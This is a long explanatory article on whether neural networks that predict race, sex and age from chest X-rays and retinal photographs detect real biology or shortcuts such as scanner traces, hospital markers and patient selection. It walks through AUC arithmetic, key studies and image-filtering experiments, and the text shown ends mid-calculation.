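# Race, sex and age in medical images: new biological signal or shortcut

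## How models come to predict race, sex and age from medical images

Deep neural networks can estimate personal characteristics from medical images that show no obvious sign of them. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that these networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray. Radiologists had tacitly assumed that race was almost invisible on an X-ray, and Gichoya's team could not isolate the image features responsible for the predictions. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) showed that such networks can predict sex and age from a photograph of the back of the eye.

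A network that predicts race, sex or age from a medical image could be using several kinds of evidence. It might detect a bodily difference that anatomists have never described, or differences in how technicians took the picture if, say, one group of patients more often went through one machine. It might also detect illness or body weight, which can differ on average between groups. These explanations can all be partly true at once, and the mixture may differ for race, sex and age. Which evidence a model uses matters for patients because regulators have been clearing image-reading AI for clinical use. It is unclear whether a model that looks for pneumonia would use a patient's race if the X-ray reveals it, or how far a doctor should trust an accurate prediction when nobody can name the evidence behind it.

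### Training a network

A computer stores a grey-scale X-ray as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A network turns that grid into a prediction through a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable weights. The retinal network that Poplin and colleagues trained had 22 million weights. The weights start at random values, so the early predictions are worthless. For each training image, the program compares the prediction with the known label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It usually goes through the whole training set more than once.

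Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, give a concrete case. They trained a network to report 14 observations on chest X-rays, among them an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The images measured 320 by 320 pixels, and the network took them in batches of 16 and went through the data three times. The labels came from a rule-based program that searched radiologists' written reports. For each observation, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

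$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if absent, and *p* is the probability the network assigns to the finding. When the finding is present, the loss is about 0.1 for a prediction of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 2.3 for 0.1. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so they change the weights the most.

This formula contains no medical knowledge. A researcher can replace the labels for lung fluid with labels for sex, leave almost everything else unchanged, and the network will learn whatever pixel patterns reduce its error in predicting sex. No one specifies which parts of the image it should use, and training does not distinguish causes from coincidences. A pattern in the ribs and a pattern in the corner of the image count equally if they reduce the loss equally.

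A network with millions of weights can also nearly memorise its training images. To guard against this, Poplin and colleagues held back a small "tuning" portion of the data and stopped training once performance on that portion no longer improved.

### The features inside

A neural network turns pixels into a prediction by computing intermediate numbers, called features. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe the usual layout in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. Successive layers transform the image until the second-to-last layer holds a compact summary of it. The final prediction layer then multiplies each number in the summary by a weight and adds up the results. DenseNet-121, the design that Irvin's team chose, reduces an image of 102,400 pixels to a summary of 1,024 numbers.

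A learned feature has no predefined meaning and may blend texture, shape and brightness from all over the image. In the older approach, specialists decide beforehand what to measure. For example, *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning* (Injety, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used software that locates the blood vessels in a retinal photograph and reports their width, density and twistiness. If one of these measurements differs between men and women, researchers know which property of the vessels differs.

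The network's summary of an image can also contain information that its task doesn't require. If a second, simple model can recover race from the 1,024 features of a network trained only to detect disease, the network encodes race. Its diagnoses may still not depend on race. Glocker and colleagues stress that the prediction layer can weight the features in a way that leaves that information unused.

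### Reading an AUC

Researchers usually measure how well models predict race and sex by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a network scores seven people for how likely they are to be male. The three men get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four women get 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair one man with one woman. The man with 0.9 outscores all four women, and the other two men each outscore three. The man has the higher score in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

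AUC depends only on the order of the scores and is unaffected by the relative size of the groups. An AUC of 0.98 therefore does not mean that 98% of the model's predictions are right. In a sample of 1,000 patients, 50 might be Black, roughly the proportion at Stanford Hospital in the data that Gichoya's team used. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 allows a cut-off that correctly flags 90% of the Black patients and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The model then flags 45 Black patients and about 48 others, so more than half of the patients it flags as Black are not. With three or more groups, researchers commonly compute one AUC per group, comparing that group with all the others combined.

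Studies of age prediction report the average size of the error in years, which means little without a baseline. Poplin and colleagues used a baseline of guessing the average age for everybody. Among British volunteers, the average error was 7.06 years for the baseline and 3.26 for their network. Among patients of a screening service for diabetic eye disease, whose ages varied more, it was 8.48 years for the baseline and 3.42 for the network.

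### What the images contain

A chest X-ray projects everything in the beam's path onto one flat image, so the ribs, spine, heart, lungs, diaphragm and breast tissue overlap. For the standard frontal view, called posteroanterior (PA), the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. When a patient cannot stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed and take an anteroposterior (AP) view, in which the beam enters from the front.

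The choice of view depends partly on how ill the patient is, so the view carries information about health. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection in which about 66% of images belong to examinations with a PA and a side view, and 33% to portable AP examinations. X-ray images also show things other than anatomy. Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, appear in 56% of the training studies that Irvin and colleagues labelled. Johnson's team blacked out names and dates printed on the images but kept marks that radiologists need, and human checkers still found text such as the abbreviation for an intensive care unit.

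A retinal photograph shows the inner surface of the back of the eye, which a camera with a microscope and a flash captures through the pupil. The optic disc appears as a bright patch on the side towards the nose, where the nerve fibres leave the eye and the blood vessels converge. The macula, about 5.5 mm across, is near the middle of the picture, with the fovea at its centre. The centre of the fovea has no blood vessels, but arteries and veins branch across the rest of the retina. The choroid, another layer of blood vessels, lies behind the retina.

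Both layers contain melanin, the pigment that also colours skin and hair, so retinal photographs have a known source of some information about ethnicity that grey-scale X-rays lack. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) scored the background colour of the retina in 44,320 British volunteers. Average scores differed strongly between ethnic groups, but the groups overlapped widely. Every group had members in every fifth of the scale, except that no Chinese participants fell in the palest fifth.

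### What the labels record

A race label in these studies is generally the category a patient chose from a list. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race as a sociopolitical construct that people devised to sort one another into a hierarchy, and distinguishes it from ancestry, a person's line of descent. US federal standards had four race categories in 1977 and five in 1997, with ethnicity as a separate question; since 2024 they have had seven categories that combine the two. The 2024 revision changed which category some people choose, without any change in their anatomy. Labels also differ between datasets, and Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because their datasets recorded that group in different ways.

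Self-reported race still overlaps with ancestry. *Comparison of Genetic and Self-Identified Ancestry in Modeling Intracerebral Hemorrhage Risk*, a study of a type of stroke, grouped participants into clusters by their DNA. Only 4.1% of White, 2.6% of Black and 2.9% of Hispanic participants fell in a cluster that did not match their own description. The study used genetic markers that are informative about ancestry, which sharpens the boundaries between clusters. A far larger analysis of 230,016 American genomes, *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, found gradients within each self-identified group instead of discrete clusters.

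Human genetic variation is continuous, but in the United States the racial category a person chooses is a fair guide to where most of their ancestors lived. Bodily traits that vary with ancestry could therefore help a network predict race even if race is not a biological kind, and so could the physical effects of poverty or discrimination. The National Academies acknowledge that scientists have not settled whether race is "biologically meaningless". Radiologists were surprised that a network could predict a social label from an image of the inside of the body, because they knew of no feature there that would reveal it.

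Some differences between the sexes, such as breast tissue, are plainly visible on a chest X-ray, so it is not very surprising that a model can predict sex from one. Predicting sex from a retinal image is more surprising, because the differences that specialists can measure there are slight. Among 6,843 healthy volunteers, Injety and colleagues found that men's retinal vessels were about 0.75 pixels narrower than women's after adjusting for age and ethnicity. The average width was about 40 pixels, and individuals typically varied around it by 3.3 pixels. If widths follow a bell curve, predicting sex from vessel width alone would give an AUC of about 0.56, barely better than chance, whereas the network that Poplin and colleagues trained on retinal images reached 0.97.

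Age leaves clearer traces. In the same healthy volunteers, retinal vessels were sparser in people in their sixties than in people in their forties, by nearly one standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). It would therefore be unsurprising if a network could tell old retinas from young ones, but precision to within a few years still needs explaining. Imprecise age labels also limit that precision. Poplin's team had only birth years for the British volunteers, so some of the recorded ages were off by months.

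### The datasets, and testing elsewhere

Much of the research uses a few large collections of images. In the table, the racial breakdowns of the two chest X-ray sets come from Gichoya and colleagues, whose patient numbers differ slightly from those in the full releases. The ethnic breakdowns of the two retinal sets, and the size given for EyePACS, are for the portions that Poplin and colleagues used to train their models.

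| Dataset | Images | Patients | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays of 65,379 people | Emergency patients at a Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 64% White, 17% Black, 4% Asian, 15% unknown |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 people | Inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 56% White, 11% Asian, 5% Black, 28% unknown |
| UK Biobank | Retinal photographs of about 68,000 people | British volunteers, aged 40–69 when they joined in 2006–2010 | 91% White, 3% Asian or Pacific Islander, 1% Black |
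| EyePACS | 1.7 million retinal photographs of 236,234 people | Patients of a US-based service that screens for diabetic eye disease at clinics worldwide, 2007–2015 | 58% Hispanic, 8% White, 5% Black |

Counts for UK Biobank vary between studies, partly because a second round of eye scans in 2012–13 added 17,090 people, according to *Ophthalmic imaging as a measure of cardiovascular and neurological health*. Rajesh and colleagues note that fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets include demographic labels such as age, sex or ethnicity. The public version of EyePACS on the competition site Kaggle has none of the three, according to *iGWAS*, a genetic study that used it.

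Where the labels do exist, they are correlated. Glocker and colleagues found that Black patients in their CheXpert sample were on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients. In their MIMIC-CXR sample, women made up 60% of the Black patients but only 43% of the White and 44% of the Asian patients. A network that could detect only age and sex would therefore predict race somewhat better than chance in either dataset.

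Researchers usually test a model first by internal validation, which uses held-out images from the same dataset. Careful teams split the data by patient, since many people have several X-rays and a network might otherwise score well by matching individuals. Internal validation cannot expose a cue that is specific to one hospital, because the test images contain it too. External validation can expose such a cue because it uses images from an institution that supplied no training data. When Gichoya and colleagues moved their X-ray models between hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, the AUC stayed above 0.91 for every racial group they studied.

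Poplin's team put their retinal models through a weaker test, using new patients from UK Biobank and EyePACS, which had also supplied the training data. Even a true external test can miss a shortcut, because hospitals have similar practices. For example, staff everywhere tend to X-ray the sickest patients in bed, so a model that relies on a cue from that practice can still perform well at another hospital.

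## What accurate prediction does and does not show

An accurate prediction of race or sex from a medical image seems to show that bodies differ between the groups in some way nobody had noticed. That conclusion rests on five claims:

1. The model predicts the trait in patients who were not in its training data.
2. The images therefore contain information that correlates with the trait.
3. That information comes from the patient's body, not from the equipment or from marks on the image.
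4. The bodily feature goes with the trait itself, not with something else that differs between the groups in this dataset, such as age.
5. Nobody has described the feature before.

A high AUC on new patients shows that medical images correlate with race, sex or age, but not whether the correlation comes from biology or from a shortcut.

Health insurance is a good test of this reasoning because insurance is a contract and isn't visible in any organ. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained networks to tell American patients with public insurance from those with private insurance. They used only frontal X-rays without abnormal findings, tubes or implants. The best network reached an AUC of 0.70 on images from Boston and 0.68 on images from Stanford. When the team assigned the Boston labels at random, the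 AUC fell to 0.51.

The images therefore contain information about insurance. Comparing against randomly shuffled labels rules out only chance as an explanation. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything in the image, so the comparison does not show whether the information comes from the scanner or the patient's body.

### Four sources of information

Information about a trait can enter an image through anatomy or physiology, the effects of a person's surroundings on their body, the way staff took the image, or the selection of patients. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) had a panel of experts consider much the same possibilities when interpreting a model's cues.

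Anatomy is the obvious source of signal, as when breast tissue reveals sex on a chest X-ray, but anatomical signal can still be misleading. In 2020, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* also reported an AUC of 0.70 for predicting insurance, with heat maps that highlighted the joints and the edges of bones. The network may have been estimating age, since nearly all Americans qualify for public insurance at 65. Age would then be a confounder, a third factor tied to both the image and the attribute. Chen's team excluded everyone aged 65 or over for this reason, and a model given only the age, race and sex of the remaining patients reached an AUC of just 0.59.

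Networks very easily detect the traces that equipment leaves in images. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) identified the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. Their fracture model did no better than chance once they matched patients on such hospital variables and on personal traits. If privately insured patients more often visit a clinic with a newer machine, the traces it leaves can help a network predict their insurance.

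The choice of whom to X-ray can create a correlation that does not exist in the wider population. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with fluid around the lungs. Doctors X-ray everyone with fluid, plus 450 of the other 900 people in the first group and 180 of the other 900 in the second. Fluid then appears in 18% of the first group's X-rays and 36% of the second's, although it is equally common in both groups. A network that detects fluid could use it to guess the group.

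Real datasets contain gaps of this kind. In the MIMIC-CXR sample that Glocker and colleagues analysed, the rate of fluid around the lungs was 27% for White and Asian patients and 16% for Black patients. We cannot tell from the dataset alone how much of that gap reflects differences in health and how much reflects who gets an X-ray.

Chen and colleagues think their insurance signal probably comes from the body, shaped over years by nutrition, stress and illness. They base this on two findings: the signal was strongest in the Boston data, which come from a single hospital, and it was concentrated in the upper and middle chest. Neither argument is strong. One hospital can own several kinds of scanner, and the team kept both standing (PA) and bedside (AP) views. When they blacked out all but one ninth of each image, the most informative piece was the top-left corner, and technicians often place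 markers in corners. The team accepts that differences in positioning or exposure remain a plausible explanation.

### Bodily differences with social causes

Even if the insurance signal comes from the body, its origin could be social. Lung size is a well-studied example. Average lung function differs between racial groups, and for a long time researchers attributed the difference to innate biology. Cooper and Stanojevic (2024), in *Is lung function in a race against time?*, instead attribute it to exposures over a lifetime, including early nutrition, respiratory infections and air quality. They note that most of the older studies did not account for socioeconomic differences.

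The rival explanation is body proportions. Two people of the same height can have trunks of different lengths, and a longer trunk holds larger lungs. *Lung Function in a Multiethnic U.S. Cohort of Adolescents and Adults* reports that earlier analyses found sitting height accounts for 35% to 53% of racial differences in lung volume. That leaves roughly half to two-thirds for other causes, and the paper also notes that lung function is lower among people from poorer backgrounds.

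Brain scans raise the same issue. *Population-level normative models reveal race- and socioeconomic-related variability in cortical thickness* compared Black and white adolescents in the United States and concluded that socioeconomic inequality largely underlies the thickness differences in brain regions that respond to threat. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that poverty caused the differences.

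A network that used lung size to predict race would be detecting real anatomy. The link between lung size and race could still come largely from where people grew up and what they breathed, and it could weaken if those conditions became more equal. "Biology or artefact" is therefore a poor way to classify the explanations, because a bodily effect of social conditions is both biological and social. Lang and colleagues included social scientists on their panel partly because clinicians and engineers might otherwise mistake such effects for innate ones.

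### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

The clearest demonstration of a network using information from outside the body comes from a study of pneumonia detection. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images.

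With a gap that large, the name of the hospital is a good predictor of pneumonia. For any cue that is either present or absent,

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_0)$$

where $p_1$ is the share of pneumonia images with the cue and $p_0$ is the share of other images with it. Of the pneumonia images at the two institutions, about 91% came from Mount Sinai, against 20% of the rest. The formula gives an AUC of about 0.86 for a rule that never looks at the lungs, and Zech's team measured 0.861.

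Networks could easily learn that rule. The team trained one to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both institutions. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it did not need it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

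To test whether pneumonia models relied on which hospital an image came from, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the institutions varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on new NIH and Mount Sinai patients | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
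| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the models did on new patients from the same two institutions, but they did no better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gains at the original institutions are far larger than their margins of error.

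Training and testing at a single hospital would not have solved the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could also use these differences to help predict it.

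### What counts as a shortcut

Cues like these are called shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes switched corners, because it had learned to use location rather than shape. Internal validation could not have exposed this, just as it cannot expose a cue specific to one hospital.

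In medical imaging, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a particular dataset without reflecting the property of interest, and that fails when conditions change. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the question. Traces left in an image by the scanner are a shortcut if researchers want to know whether bodies differ by race, but they are good evidence if researchers want to know whether someone who obtains an X-ray could learn the patient's race from it.

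Whether a shortcut fails also depends on which conditions change. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that detects the tube would work at any hospital where most X-rays show patients already under treatment, but it would fail in an emergency department, where patients do not have a tube yet.

### Knee X-rays, pain and refried beans

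Black patients and poorer patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose knees radiologists grade as equally damaged on X-rays. Some researchers suspected that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. A team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley trained a network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray itself rather than from the radiologists' grade. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presented the result as a definitive answer to where the extra pain came from.

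According to slides on the study published by the National Academies, adjusting for the radiologists' grade shrank the racial gap in pain by 9%, and adjusting for the network's prediction shrank it by 43%. The slides conclude that if an image of the knee predicts the pain, then the pain "is in the knee". This matters because using the network's score in place of the radiologists' grade would double the share of Black patients' painful knees that qualify for treatment.

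The conclusion is plausible, because knee damage causes pain and a radiologist's grade is a coarse summary that could easily miss some of the damage. But the 43% figure alone cannot establish it. If a network detected only race and predicted the average pain of each racial group, adjusting for its predictions would remove the entire racial gap even though the network had measured no damage. Predictions that track pain among patients of the same race are better evidence. Predictions that identify the more painful of one person's two knees are stronger still, because the person's race, income and clinic are the same for both knees.

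Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling used X-rays from the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, calls it moderate. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024), the network's predictions drew on race, sex, the city where the X-ray was taken and the model of the scanner, all of which can correlate with diet. Some of those cues may reflect real anatomy, such as the difference in size between men's and women's bones, but eating beans doesn't cause those differences.

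Removing the cues did not help much. Hill reported that when the team stopped the network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before. Researchers who correct for the scanner and the clinic therefore can't assume that the remaining accuracy comes from the body.

The bean result does not refute the pain result, because damage inside a knee can cause pain but cannot make anyone avoid beans. We can tell the two apart because of what doctors already know about knees, not because of the networks' accuracy. When nobody knows of a mechanism behind a prediction, as with race from a chest X-ray, doctors have no such knowledge to judge it by. Hill says the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine.

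### When a signal counts as new biology

Before anyone calls a signal new biology, it should persist when the site and device change, be measurable independently of the network, be absent when its supposed cause is absent, and be previously unknown. A bodily effect of poverty or pollution can meet all four conditions, so the cause need not be innate.

If a model still predicts accurately at a new hospital, that rules out cues such as Mount Sinai's reversed images, but not chest tubes, which hospitals everywhere use. Testing at a new hospital can also reject a real signal. If dirty air in one city has reduced the lung capacity of one racial group, lung size will help to predict race there but may be useless in a city where everyone breathes the same air, even though the bodily difference in the first city is real.

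Independent measurement helps to resolve such cases. Researchers have to name the feature, measure it without the network and show that it differs between the groups. If lung volume differs between the groups in one city but not in the other, the failed prediction reflects a difference in the people rather than the scanner. Chen and colleagues call for such studies of insurance, relating measured anatomy and imaging settings to patients' economic circumstances.

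The prediction also has to change when its supposed cause does. If a network's pain score reflects joint damage, a patient with one damaged knee and one healthy knee should get a high score only for the damaged knee. If both knees score equally high, the network is probably detecting something about the patient or the clinic.

Showing that a cue is new requires a search of the existing literature, which is how Lang's panel checked the cues it identified. A network may well have found something that specialists measured long ago. For example, if a network turned out to predict race from lung size, it would be using a difference that doctors were already recording in the nineteenth century.

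## Where race information sits in a chest X-ray

Nobody has identified the feature that reveals race on a chest X-ray, so researchers degrade the images or hide parts of them, then measure how well neural networks still predict race. Gichoya and colleagues ran many such experiments and found race information at every scale of detail and in most parts of the chest. This could come from a single diffuse cue or from a few ordinary features that repeat across the image.

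### Accuracy across hospitals and body parts

The team trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University, which holds 227,872 chest X-rays of 90,518 patients, 47% of them Black. Each network classified patients as Asian, Black or White. The team used three standard designs (ResNet34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), all pretrained on everyday photographs. The table gives the AUCs for ResNet34 as a range across the three racial groups.

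| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.981–0.986 | 0.947–0.962 | 0.914–0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955–0.974 | 0.980–0.981 | 0.915–0.968 |
| Emory | 0.964–0.970 | 0.947–0.973 | 0.969–0.992 |

The AUCs were generally a little lower when the networks were tested at a hospital other than the one they were trained at, so some of what they learned was specific to one hospital, but most of it carried over. The two lowest AUCs were for Asian patients at Emory, who made up under 4% of the patients there.

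AUCs were also high for other kinds of image, though the team could compare only Black and White patients in them. For chest CT, which images the body in slices, the AUC was 0.96 when the team averaged the predictions for all of a patient's slices, and 0.87 and 0.90 in two outside collections. It was about 0.91 for X-rays of the neck from the side and 0.81 for mammograms. For hand X-rays, the paper reports 0.91 in one table and 0.87 in another, and either figure could be off by several hundredths because that collection included only 691 people.

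*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, gave a higher figure for mammograms than the published version: 0.84 in one table and 0.91 in another. In *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI*, Ridley reports that several rounds of peer review led to significant changes and new experiments. Where the two versions disagree, the published numbers are the ones to use.

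One earlier result conflicts with these findings. The 2020 study that predicted insurance from chest X-rays also tried to predict race, in 1,296 patients at another institution, and Gichoya's team cites its AUC as only 0.66, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.79. That study trained its network on other hospitals' X-rays, then adjusted only the final layers. Gichoya's team suspects this lowered the result but could not check without access to the images. The higher figures deserve more weight because they come from three large collections and agree with one another.

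### Two ways to damage an image

In some experiments, the team trained a new network on damaged images. If that network predicts race well, the damaged images still contain information about race. In others, they tested a network trained on intact X-rays on damaged ones. Accuracy can then fall because the information is gone or because the damaged images are unlike the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that nobody can tell these two causes apart without retraining. High accuracy without retraining still shows that the network's existing method works on what is left of the image.

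The table separates the experiments on this basis. All of them used MIMIC-CXR. The detailed figures for resolution, ninths of the image and lungs come from *Reading Race*, and those for noise, blur and hidden regions come from the published paper.

| Change to the X-rays | New network trained? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| Shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | Yes | 0.78–0.79 |
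| Shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| One ninth of the image removed | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Random noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Lungs removed | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Only the lungs kept | No | 0.68–0.74 |
| Region that the network weighted most hidden | No | 0.67 or more |

The team ran most of these tests with DenseNet-121, which scored 0.93 to 0.94 on intact images. The resolution tests used ResNet34, which scored about 0.97.

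A network can predict race slightly better than chance from a 4 × 4 image, which has only sixteen brightness values and shows no ribs or texture, so the broad layout of light and dark must differ a little between the groups. Build, posture or exposure could each cause this. Most of the gain in AUC comes as resolution rises from 16 × 16 pixels, where the AUC is about 0.73, to 160 × 160. If the detector is about 40 cm wide, each pixel in a 160 × 160 image covers roughly 2.5 mm of it. A network can therefore predict race very well without microscopic texture or any other detail finer than that.

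The noise and blur results are harder to use. Both come from a network that was not trained on noisy or blurred X-rays, so the drop from 0.94 is weak evidence of how much race information the damage destroyed. The numbers are also uncertain. The text of *Reading Race* gives the same two ranges as the published paper, with 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred images, but its table gives that range for noisy images and 0.59 to 0.64 for blurred ones. Either the text or the table appears to contain an error.

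### Filtering by frequency

Shrinking an image removes fine detail and keeps coarse shapes. To do the reverse as well, Gichoya's team used frequency filtering. Any grey-scale image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own width, direction and strength. Wide stripes build up large shapes, such as the dark lungs on either side of the pale heart. Narrow ones supply edges and texture. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave:

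$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y} f(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}$$

Here *f(x, y)* is the brightness of a pixel, *N* is the width of the image in pixels, and *u* and *v* are the number of cycles that the wave completes across and down the image. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Transform the X-ray into a grid of wave strengths, with the widest stripes at the centre of the grid and the narrowest at its edges.
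2. Draw a circle of diameter *d* around the centre. A low-pass filter sets everything outside the circle to zero, and a high-pass filter sets everything inside it to zero.
3. Apply the inverse transform, which adds the remaining waves back together into a picture.
4. Train a new network on the filtered pictures, and test it on filtered pictures of other patients.

The networks predicted race well from low-pass filtered images until the filter's diameter shrank to around 10, when the images also looked badly degraded. This agrees with the resolution test. A diameter of 10 keeps waves of up to five cycles, the most a 10 × 10 image can hold, and networks trained on images of about that size scored around 0.7.

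The high-pass result got more attention. Performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although the filtered images lost all recognisable structures at much smaller diameters. The radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

*Reading Race* is inconsistent about the size of that filter. Its methods define *d* as the diameter of the circle, but a figure caption defines "diameter" as the radius. If the team filtered the images at 224 × 224 pixels, DenseNet-121's input size, a circle with a diameter of 100 removes 16% of the waves and leaves details about two pixels wide. A circle with a radius of 100 removes 63% and leaves almost nothing except the finest grain. It would be unsurprising for race information to survive the smaller filter, since two-pixel details include the outlines of bones.

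The preprint's tests on narrow bands show that race information exists at many scales. For each test, the team kept only the waves in a ring between two circles and trained a network on the result. The AUC for telling White patients from the others was 0.86 for the ring from 10 to 25, 0.86 for 25 to 50, 0.87 for 50 to 75, 0.85 for 75 to 100, 0.84 for 100 to 125 and 0.75 for 125 to 150. The rings share no waves, so each must contain some race information of its own.

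It does not follow that there are six different cues. A sharp edge is made of waves of every width. Black and white stripes with crisp borders, for example, are the sum

$$\tfrac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x+\tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x+\tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x+\tfrac{1}{7}\sin 7x+\dots\right)$$

Without the first few terms, the rest still mark where the borders are. The outline of a rib or collarbone likewise contributes to every ring, so a network could recover part of its shape from any of them. Even if race affected only the shape of a few bones on the X-ray, the filtering experiments could have given similar results.

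### Unreadable images are not empty

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the study, treated the high-pass result as a sign of "superhuman capacities" in MIT News' *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*. The comparison with people is less clear. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) notes that in ordinary photographs, the power of a wave falls roughly with the square of its frequency. A wave with 50 cycles is then about one fiftieth the height of a wave with one cycle. If X-rays are similar, a high-pass filter removes nearly all the contrast, so the image looks like a flat grey square even if every edge is still in it.

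Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found the same effect in photographs of everyday objects. Networks trained on severely high-pass-filtered photographs still identified the right object more than half the time, even though the features were nearly invisible to people until the researchers rescaled the contrast. A network can use such faint differences because it can multiply them by large weights. To find out whether the X-ray networks have an ability that radiologists lack, someone would have to show radiologists the filtered X-rays with the contrast restored.

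Contrast doesn't explain everything that networks can do with poor images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), people identified about 94% of small photographs of ten kinds of object, but only 19% when they saw just 5% of the pixels. Networks classified the same scattered pixels very accurately. The information still came from ordinary objects and their surroundings, so people's inability to read an image is weak evidence that a network is using an exotic cue in it.

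### One ninth of the chest

The team also looked for the information by place. They divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid and trained a new network with one of the nine patches blacked out. Whichever patch they removed, the AUC for telling White patients from the others was 0.90 or 0.91. Then they trained networks on a single patch, enlarged to the size of a whole image:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
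|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Only the top row of patches comes close to matching the whole image, so Gichoya and colleagues are generous in concluding that one ninth of the image is in most cases almost as good. A network with an AUC of 0.82 puts twice as many pairs of patients in the wrong order as one with 0.91. The information about race clearly decreases towards the bottom of the image and nearly disappears in the bottom centre. The top row usually contains the collarbones, the upper ribs and the soft tissue of the shoulders and lower neck. Technicians' corner markers can't be the main reason the top row did best, since its middle patch did slightly better than its two corners.

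The patches also repeat one another. If a network's scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages of the two groups are *d* standard deviations apart, the AUC is

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Separate pieces of evidence, if independent, combine by adding their squared gaps:

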